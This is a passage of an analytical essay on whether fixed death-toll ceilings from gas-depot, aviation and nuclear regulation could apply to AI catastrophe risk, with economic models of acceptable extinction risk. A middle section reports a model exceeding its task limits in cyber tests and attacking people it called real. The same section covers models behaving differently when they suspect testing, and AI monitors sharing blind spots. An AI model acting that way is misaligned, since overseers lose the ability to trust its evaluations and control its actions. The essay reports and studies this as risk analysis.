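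That is a much looser limit than Hong Kong's, because it is set per flight hour instead of per year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a three-in-a-million chance per year of a particular catastrophic failure, which is 3,000 times Hong Kong's cut-off. The number of deaths is also far smaller.

The figure comes from British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures combined. Checking the combined total for every aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed there were no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion.

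Engineers measure how often an aircraft's parts fail and calculate how often several fail together, rather than test the aircraft for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and can land safely with either. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire or a shared programming error, the frequency rises to about 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to check for shared causes, including leaking fluids, bird strikes and maintenance mistakes.

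It also has a rule that doesn't depend on probability. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and the failure must not be catastrophic. The exceptions are very narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. The rule protects passengers if someone has misjudged how reliable a part is.

Even a calculated result below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For complex software, manufacturers also have to check the requirements, design and testing systematically, because a table of component failures doesn't reveal design mistakes. The FAA exempts some emergency equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds.

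Regulators can check this approach against accident records. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era figures because aircraft designed under its combination of numbers and engineering rules have had an acceptable record in service. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more common disasters. For a model of extinction risk, that test works only if the smaller disasters have the same causes as extinction would.

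### Practical elimination

Nuclear regulators are most concerned about a large release of radioactive material that happens before people nearby can escape. They expect designers of new plants to "practically eliminate" it. Under International Atomic Energy Agency standards, a designer can do this by showing either that the conditions for such a release are physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", that they are extremely unlikely.

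Whether an accident is physically impossible depends on the laws of nature and on the plant staying as designed. For example, if nitrogen fills the building around a reactor, hydrogen can't explode there because there isn't enough oxygen. The other route needs a frequency estimate and reasons to trust it. Requiring high confidence addresses the problem that Ord and colleagues raised, because a tiny estimate from a doubtful model doesn't meet that requirement.

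*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of evidence that nuclear regulators use. In a deterministic analysis, engineers take a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, and make pessimistic assumptions, such as a safety system failing at the same moment. The plant passes if it stays within set limits on temperature and radiation. In a probabilistic analysis, they trace thousands of possible accident sequences and estimate the frequency of each from past failures, component tests and expert judgement. The probabilistic method gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way the fixed list had not captured well.

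Owners of Hong Kong's gas depots can often argue that an accident above the ceiling is close to physically impossible. If a tank holds too little gas to reach 1,000 people, its owner doesn't need to estimate how often tanks burst. A mistake in the argument is also less dangerous, because the amount of gas limits the explosion even if the model of it is badly wrong. The ceiling doesn't ban these depots, since an owner who can't show that a large explosion is rare enough can store less gas.

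### Can AI developers offer guarantees?

Touzet and colleagues reviewed risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine deterministic requirements, which a system either meets or doesn't, with estimates of probability, but the balance varies. Banks rely mostly on probabilities but also have to show that they would survive a specified recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies mostly on deterministic requirements. The programme's engineers need evidence that others can verify to certify a submarine, such as tests of the hull's strength under pressure. They don't accept probabilistic risk assessments for this purpose, because nobody can verify them.

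Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of evidence too. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to provide deterministic proofs of safety against them.

Their survey supports the first conclusion better than the second. The deterministic rules in these industries show that a system can withstand certain listed events, but they don't reduce the probability of disaster to zero. A bank that passes its stress test can still fail in a crisis that nobody listed. In cybersecurity, the main deterministic tool they describe is a score for how severe a software weakness is, which guarantees nothing. A proof about an AI system would also rest on assumptions about the world, so the formula of Ord and colleagues would still apply. A good proof could make a flaw much less likely without ruling it out.

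Touzet and colleagues say that current AI can't supply such proofs. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, whereas developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well on data, and nobody has a blueprint of the resulting logic. A general-purpose model can also be used in so many ways that engineers can't list every accident it must withstand. It may get around a safety rule that seemed to have no gaps. Nor can anyone safely test a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues call for more research on AI systems that developers could prove safe.

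Probabilistic methods have trouble for some of the same reasons. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, note that these methods assume analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, and that language models can fail in ways that hide their own errors. One adaptation for AI sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood instead of giving exact probabilities. The bands may accurately reflect how little analysts know, but a developer who can't be more precise will struggle to show that a risk is below one in a billion.

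### Published estimates for AI

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far higher than the figures in these industries. The table uses estimates collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Most have no time period, so the last two columns show the yearly chance if each estimate covered ten years or a century, with the risk spread evenly.

| Person | Estimate | Per year over ten years | Per year over a century |
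|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | 60% | 9% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 1.0–2.8% | 0.11–0.29% |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | 1.0–2.2% | 0.11–0.22% |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no figure but thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% per year, which is ten million times one in a billion. Even spread over a century, the lowest figure in the table is about a million times Hong Kong's cut-off.

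Someone who thinks these people are wrong could still have trouble getting below the cut-off. Suppose a sceptic gives the 10% estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and is otherwise sure that AI poses no danger. The sceptic's estimate is then one in a million per year (10⁻⁴ × 1%), which is 1,000 times the cut-off. To get down to one in a billion, the sceptic would have to give the 10% estimate no more than a one in ten million chance of being right.

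### Are the estimates too weak to use?

There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability, himself included, is "just making a wild guess". Axios adds that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The estimates also mostly concern future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, so a company might reasonably claim a much lower risk for the model it is about to release.

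Nobody can check the guesses against results either. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check against. The sceptic's 1 in 10,000 has no better basis. Few people can tell whether their doubt about a theory is 1 in 10,000 or one in ten million, and the answer determines whether the risk is above or below the cut-off.

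These objections show that 10% should not be treated as a measured accident rate, but they don't help a developer who has to meet Hong Kong's ceiling. If every estimate is a guess, then "less than one in a billion per year" is also a guess, and a much more precise one than "somewhere between 1% and 50%".

The ceiling's practical effect therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Since the aviation fuel case, a Hong Kong developer has had to quantify even accidents that experts consider incredible. Under that rule, the ceiling would for now prohibit a company from releasing an AI that might kill 1,000 people, because the company would need evidence that nobody can yet provide. If a regulator instead had to prove that the risk was above one in a billion, it would lack the same evidence, and the ceiling might not prevent any releases.

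Putting the burden on developers wouldn't forbid all AI. A program that sorts holiday photographs has no plausible way to kill 1,000 people, and its developer could show this with a short argument, as the owner of a very small gas tank could. The burden would fall mainly on developers of systems with broad abilities and access to the outside world.

### Tests that models recognise

Developers would need an impractical number of tests to supply the missing evidence. A model that behaves well in all of 10,000 test runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion real tasks would include about 300,000 failures, though most would presumably be minor.

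So far, some failures have been common enough to appear in small tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because AISI had given the model internet access and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release were off. None of these nine runs was a catastrophe, but in each the model acted outside its limits, which is how many of the feared catastrophes would begin.

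The model's explanations make the results harder to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think nothing is real.

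Good behaviour is also weaker evidence if a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic counts the cases in which awareness of a test appears to shape a real choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that such cases made up 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

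If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, that is a worse problem than a small sample. Running more tests reduces the error from chance, but even a million tests without a failure could leave the model's behaviour outside tests unknown. Aircraft parts don't pose this problem because they can't detect that they are being tested.

Developers could also add layers of protection, as aircraft designers do. Three independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous act in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion. But according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. If similar training gives both agents the same blind spot, they could fail together, like the two flight computers with a shared programming error. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)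 also found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

It would help if testers could at least show that a model was unable to cause a catastrophe, just as a small tank holds too little gas to cause one. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but the results didn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate several weeks of advanced research, based partly on the trend in earlier models and information supplied by Anthropic. That judgement is useful, but "probably" allows for a chance far above one in a billion.

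Anthropic doesn't claim such low probabilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states safety claims in words, such as that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The company has raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the August report for the reason, which is greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the company had become less sure that its safety argument was sound.

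## Whether a fixed limit can ignore benefits and displaced risks

Better evidence would settle only part of the disagreement about ceilings on deaths. A regulator who enforced a ceiling would sometimes reject a project that saves more lives than it endangers, even if the regulator knew every probability exactly. Supporters of a ceiling think avoiding the largest accidents justifies rejecting such projects. Critics object that one number shouldn't override every other consideration.

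### Two nearly identical plants

Suppose two chemical plants each have one possible serious accident, with a frequency of 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The accident would kill 990 people at the first plant and 1,010 at the second. Both plants are just under Hong Kong's sloping line, read as 10⁻³/N, so the first plant passes. The second also has to meet the limit of one in a billion per year at 1,000 deaths, and it exceeds that limit by a factor of 980.

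The first plant has 0.00097 expected deaths per year and the second has 0.00099, a difference of one death in about 51,000 years. If preventing a death is worth $7 million, removing that difference is worth about $137 a year. Analysts also can't reliably tell two such plants apart, because a small change in the share of people they assume are indoors can change the estimated toll by hundreds.

But the second owner has less to do than the factor of 980 suggests, because the plant would also comply if the accident killed 11 fewer people, which might only mean storing slightly less gas. An owner whose accident would kill 5,000 could not comply so easily. The ceiling is therefore most arbitrary for the sites that can most easily comply with it.

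### Splitting a store or capping the population

Whether complying with the ceiling makes anyone safer depends on how the owner complies. Suppose an explosives store would kill 1,500 people if it blew up, and the frequency of such an explosion is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The store meets the sloping line, but its frequency is 400 times the ceiling's limit, so the owner splits the store in two. The reach of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so an explosion of half the stock would still cover about 63% of the area and kill about 945 people. The table assumes that each half explodes as often as the original store.

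| Arrangement | Worst accident | Expected deaths per year | Meets the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 1,500 deaths | 0.00060 | No |
| Two halves in equally crowded places | 945 deaths | 0.00076 | Yes |
| Two halves, but one explosion in 100 sets off the other half | 1,500 deaths | 0.00076 | No, by a factor of eight |
| One half moved to a place with 50 people in reach | 945 deaths | 0.00040 | Yes |

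Splitting the store in two within a crowded area satisfies the rule but raises expected deaths by about a quarter. The split would lower expected deaths only if each half were at least a fifth less likely to explode than the original store. Moving half the stock away from people lowers expected deaths by a third.

Capping the nearby population has a similar weakness. Suppose 900 people live near a depot that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone nearby, and planners refuse to allow a block of flats for 300 more. If the 300 settle somewhere safe, the refusal prevents 0.0003 expected deaths per year. If they move next to another depot with the same chance of such an explosion and 600 neighbours, both depots comply with the cap, but total expected deaths are the same as if the planners had approved the flats.

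The verdict can also depend on whether officials judge two hazards together or apart, even without a ceiling. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with a limit of 1/N. One system kills ten people once in ten years, and another kills 100 people once in a century. Each is exactly at its limit. If officials combine the systems and add their limits, the total reaches only 55% of the combined limit, so two systems that each exceeded their own limit by 80% would pass as a pair. If officials instead kept the original limit for the pair, the pair would exceed it by 10%, even though each system passes on its own.

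An AI developer can't cap the population near its system, but it could try splitting the work among several systems, each with too little access to kill many people. This works only if the systems fail separately. Copies of one model may share a flaw and so could fail together, as two stores can when an explosion in one sets off the other.

### Why keep a sharp edge

The main argument for a fixed limit on deaths is that officials can enforce it, because it leaves less to dispute. An inspector can count tonnes of gas and homes within reach much more easily than establish whether an accident happens once in a million years or once in three million. An owner who wants approval also has a reason to estimate the frequency low and the benefits high, and may know the plant far better than the regulator does.

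A fixed limit also guards against a series of small concessions. If officials approve the plant whose accident would kill 1,010 people because it is hardly worse than the one that would kill 990, they have the same reason to allow 1,030 deaths, and then 1,050. Each step adds about $137 a year in expected harm. After 50 steps, they would be allowing about 2,000 deaths without having decided to accept an accident of that size.

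A critic can answer that 50 such steps still add up to only about $7,000 a year, so accepting them all may be right. A defender of the fixed limit must also show either that a large accident is worse than the sum of its deaths or that officials will misjudge the individual steps. Such misjudgment is plausible when the owner supplies most of the figures.

A fixed limit is also open to bargaining. Hong Kong's officials adopted a higher ceiling for landslides, and Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

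### Projects that save lives

Suppose a waterworks stores chlorine that prevents 20 deaths from disease each year, and a leak that kills 1,200 people is expected once in ten million years. Leaks would then cause an average of 0.00012 deaths per year, so the chlorine would prevent more than 100,000 deaths for each one it causes. The store would still exceed the ceiling by a factor of 100.

Defenders of the ceiling would ask whether the waterworks has a safer alternative. If it can make chlorine on site as needed, as some in Hong Kong now do, the big store's only benefit is the money it saves over that method, because those 20 lives a year would be saved either way. A ceiling does the most damage when there is no alternative, and officials who never consider benefits won't recognize those cases.

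Kent calls the objection that a fixed limit ignores benefits partially fair. He thinks it fails against his comparison with 120 certain deaths, because anyone who would refuse to run the Brookhaven collider if it were certain to kill that many people has already taken its scientific value into account. But he accepts that benefits might justify a looser limit than the 10⁻¹⁵ per year he derived from radiation rules. Besides producing knowledge, the experiments might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

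The arithmetic supports this concession when the estimated risk is very low. If the collider had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a discovery that saved a billion people, it would save 0.001 lives in expectation. That far exceeds the 0.000006 expected deaths from a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of killing six billion. But to outweigh 120 expected deaths, the chance of such a discovery would have to be above one in eight million. Kent adds that people can just as easily imagine unlikely discoveries that do great harm, so the argument requires confidence that science does more good than harm.

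He argues that benefits can show that a real risk is worth taking, but can never make it negligible. The collider's defenders hadn't argued that the benefits justified the risk. An AI company that calls its risk justified likewise has to explain what people get in return, which it could avoid by calling the risk negligible.

### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

Economists have tried to calculate how large a risk AI's benefits could justify. Their answers depend heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption improves their life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve a life.

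The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. If the yearly chance is 2%, society shouldn't start at all with either value of γ. Jones calls both yearly chances "completely made up".

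His second model doesn't need them. It gives the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in exchange for an AI's benefits, assuming consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
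| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

A short calculation reproduces the 7.1%. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, a γ of 2 means that no amount of wealth can raise a life above 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk if the alternative were no growth at all. But ordinary growth would eventually bring the same improvement. At Jones's discount rate, this halves the value of having it immediately, which lowers the limit to one in 14, or 7.1%.

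Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does, because the value of extra years doesn't diminish the way the value of extra wealth does. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double to 200 years, and Jones's planner would accept more than a one-in-four chance of extinction even with γ at 3. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in one of Jones's examples with longer lives, because future generations would live longer too.

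These large figures come from comparing using the AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make it safer. Under his assumptions, halving the death rate would prevent about 40 million deaths a year among eight billion people, so a ten-year delay would leave about 400 million deaths unprevented. That equals the expected deaths from a 5% chance of extinction. If ten years of safety research could reduce the risk by more than five percentage points, waiting would save lives even without counting future generations.

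Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter limits with a similar method. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that society discounts the future at 3% a year. Their planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction with γ at 1, but only 0.28% at 1.5 (misprinted in their text as 0.0028%) and about 0.001% at 2. With γ at 1.5, the planner would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years later, because at that discount rate the distant future hardly counts.

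Their 0.001% is far below the several per cent that Jones's planner accepts at the same curvature, γ, because the two models have different starting points. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ at 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, against six in Jones's model. People would then have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. Jones bases his figure on what people pay to avoid a risk of death, so his limits are more credible for people who care mainly about their own lives.

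Even the strictest of these results, about one in 87,000, is more than 10,000 times larger than one in a billion. Anyone who accepts this kind of calculation would find Hong Kong's ceiling far too strict for AI. But if γ is 2 or more and AI brings only wealth, a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable in both models. The strongest case for accepting such a risk depends on medical progress that people couldn't get more safely.

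The models also leave out the main reason for a ceiling. Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between a certain loss of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of death is 10% in both cases. F-N charts exist because many people reject that equivalence. Growiec and Prettner suggest rejecting it for extinction because when individuals die, others can have children and continue the species, but extinction leaves nobody to do so.

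Besides using AI or refusing it, a society can spend money to reduce its risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight given to future generations. A fixed limit gives no guidance on how much to spend once a project is below it.

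### Could faster progress be safer?

Refusing to develop technology leaves existing dangers in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who care only about long-term survival should often want faster progress. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. Unless that chance falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace. If it does fall, faster progress shortens the dangerous period, while stopping would make it permanent.

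The extended model includes a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so the government spends more on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At 1 or below, extra consumption stays so attractive that the government never cuts the risk fast enough.

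In their main example, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, the current risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If an AI system produced the jump but carried a one-off extinction risk above about 1.1%, it would lower humanity's chance of survival on balance.

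The argument works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from creating something new, such as the first superintelligent system, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress may lower the total risk, raise it or make no difference, and that stopping completely is safest. They also assume that all technology speeds up together and that governments respond well. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety rules improve on a fixed timetable, a good chance of survival can become certain catastrophe.

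A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of progress is "typically positive" and may easily be high. That is a reason not to halt technological progress in general, but it doesn't show that any particular dangerous system should go ahead.

The extinction risk added by refusing AI also depends on how long the refusal lasts. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction per year and a safe AI would halve it. Going without AI for a century would add nearly five percentage points to the total risk, but a ten-year delay would add only half a point. Most of the danger would have to be man-made, because natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year, according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Governments could reduce some of the man-made risk without AI, for example by cutting nuclear arsenals.

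Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle used in some industries, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if the same effort reduces other risks by at least as much. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. Under a fixed ceiling, one such risk rules out the model, even if the model would prevent a worse disaster elsewhere.

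### If one developer stops

A developer that stops may leave the work to someone else. Suppose two companies are racing to build the first superintelligent system, and whichever wins will determine what happens to everyone. The careful company would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and the careless one 3%. If the careful company is ahead and drops out, the risk triples.

This objection is strong against a limit that one company sets for itself, but much weaker against a limit that binds both, because then neither may build the system. Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation, so a manufacturer can't gain an advantage by choosing a looser one. A national limit on AI would still leave foreign developers free to continue, and an international one would need inspections and penalties. Growiec and Prettner warn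 that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to gamble, or who feel that competition forces them to.

A common limit doesn't solve everything. If everyone stops, pandemics and nuclear weapons remain, and so do the diseases that AI might have cured.

### Judging each developer by what it adds

Another response to competition is to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on whether AI models create risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models that anyone can download. If such a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, it adds very little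 risk. Models beyond the existing frontier would get the most intensive checks, and models well below it would get lighter ones. However, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

This is sensible for deciding whether one company's withdrawal would help. If ten models already explain how to make a poison, removing an eleventh achieves almost nothing. It works less well for accidents. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, even if they have identical abilities.

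Marginal limits can also let the total risk climb without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by up to a tenth of its current level. If the chance starts at 0.1% and every release uses its full allowance, it reaches about 1% after 24 releases. Each company can truthfully say that it made little difference. If two companies are both about to release the same dangerous ability, each can even argue that its own release adds no danger given the other's, although the danger would disappear if both held back.

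A regulator could prevent this by measuring every model against a baseline from a fixed date instead of against the latest release. Alternatively, it could cap the total risk and divide it among developers, as Concorde's regulators divided theirs among kinds of system failure. Under a shared cap, a developer that arrived after others had used up the allowance would have to wait for them to reduce their risk, even if its own model added very little.
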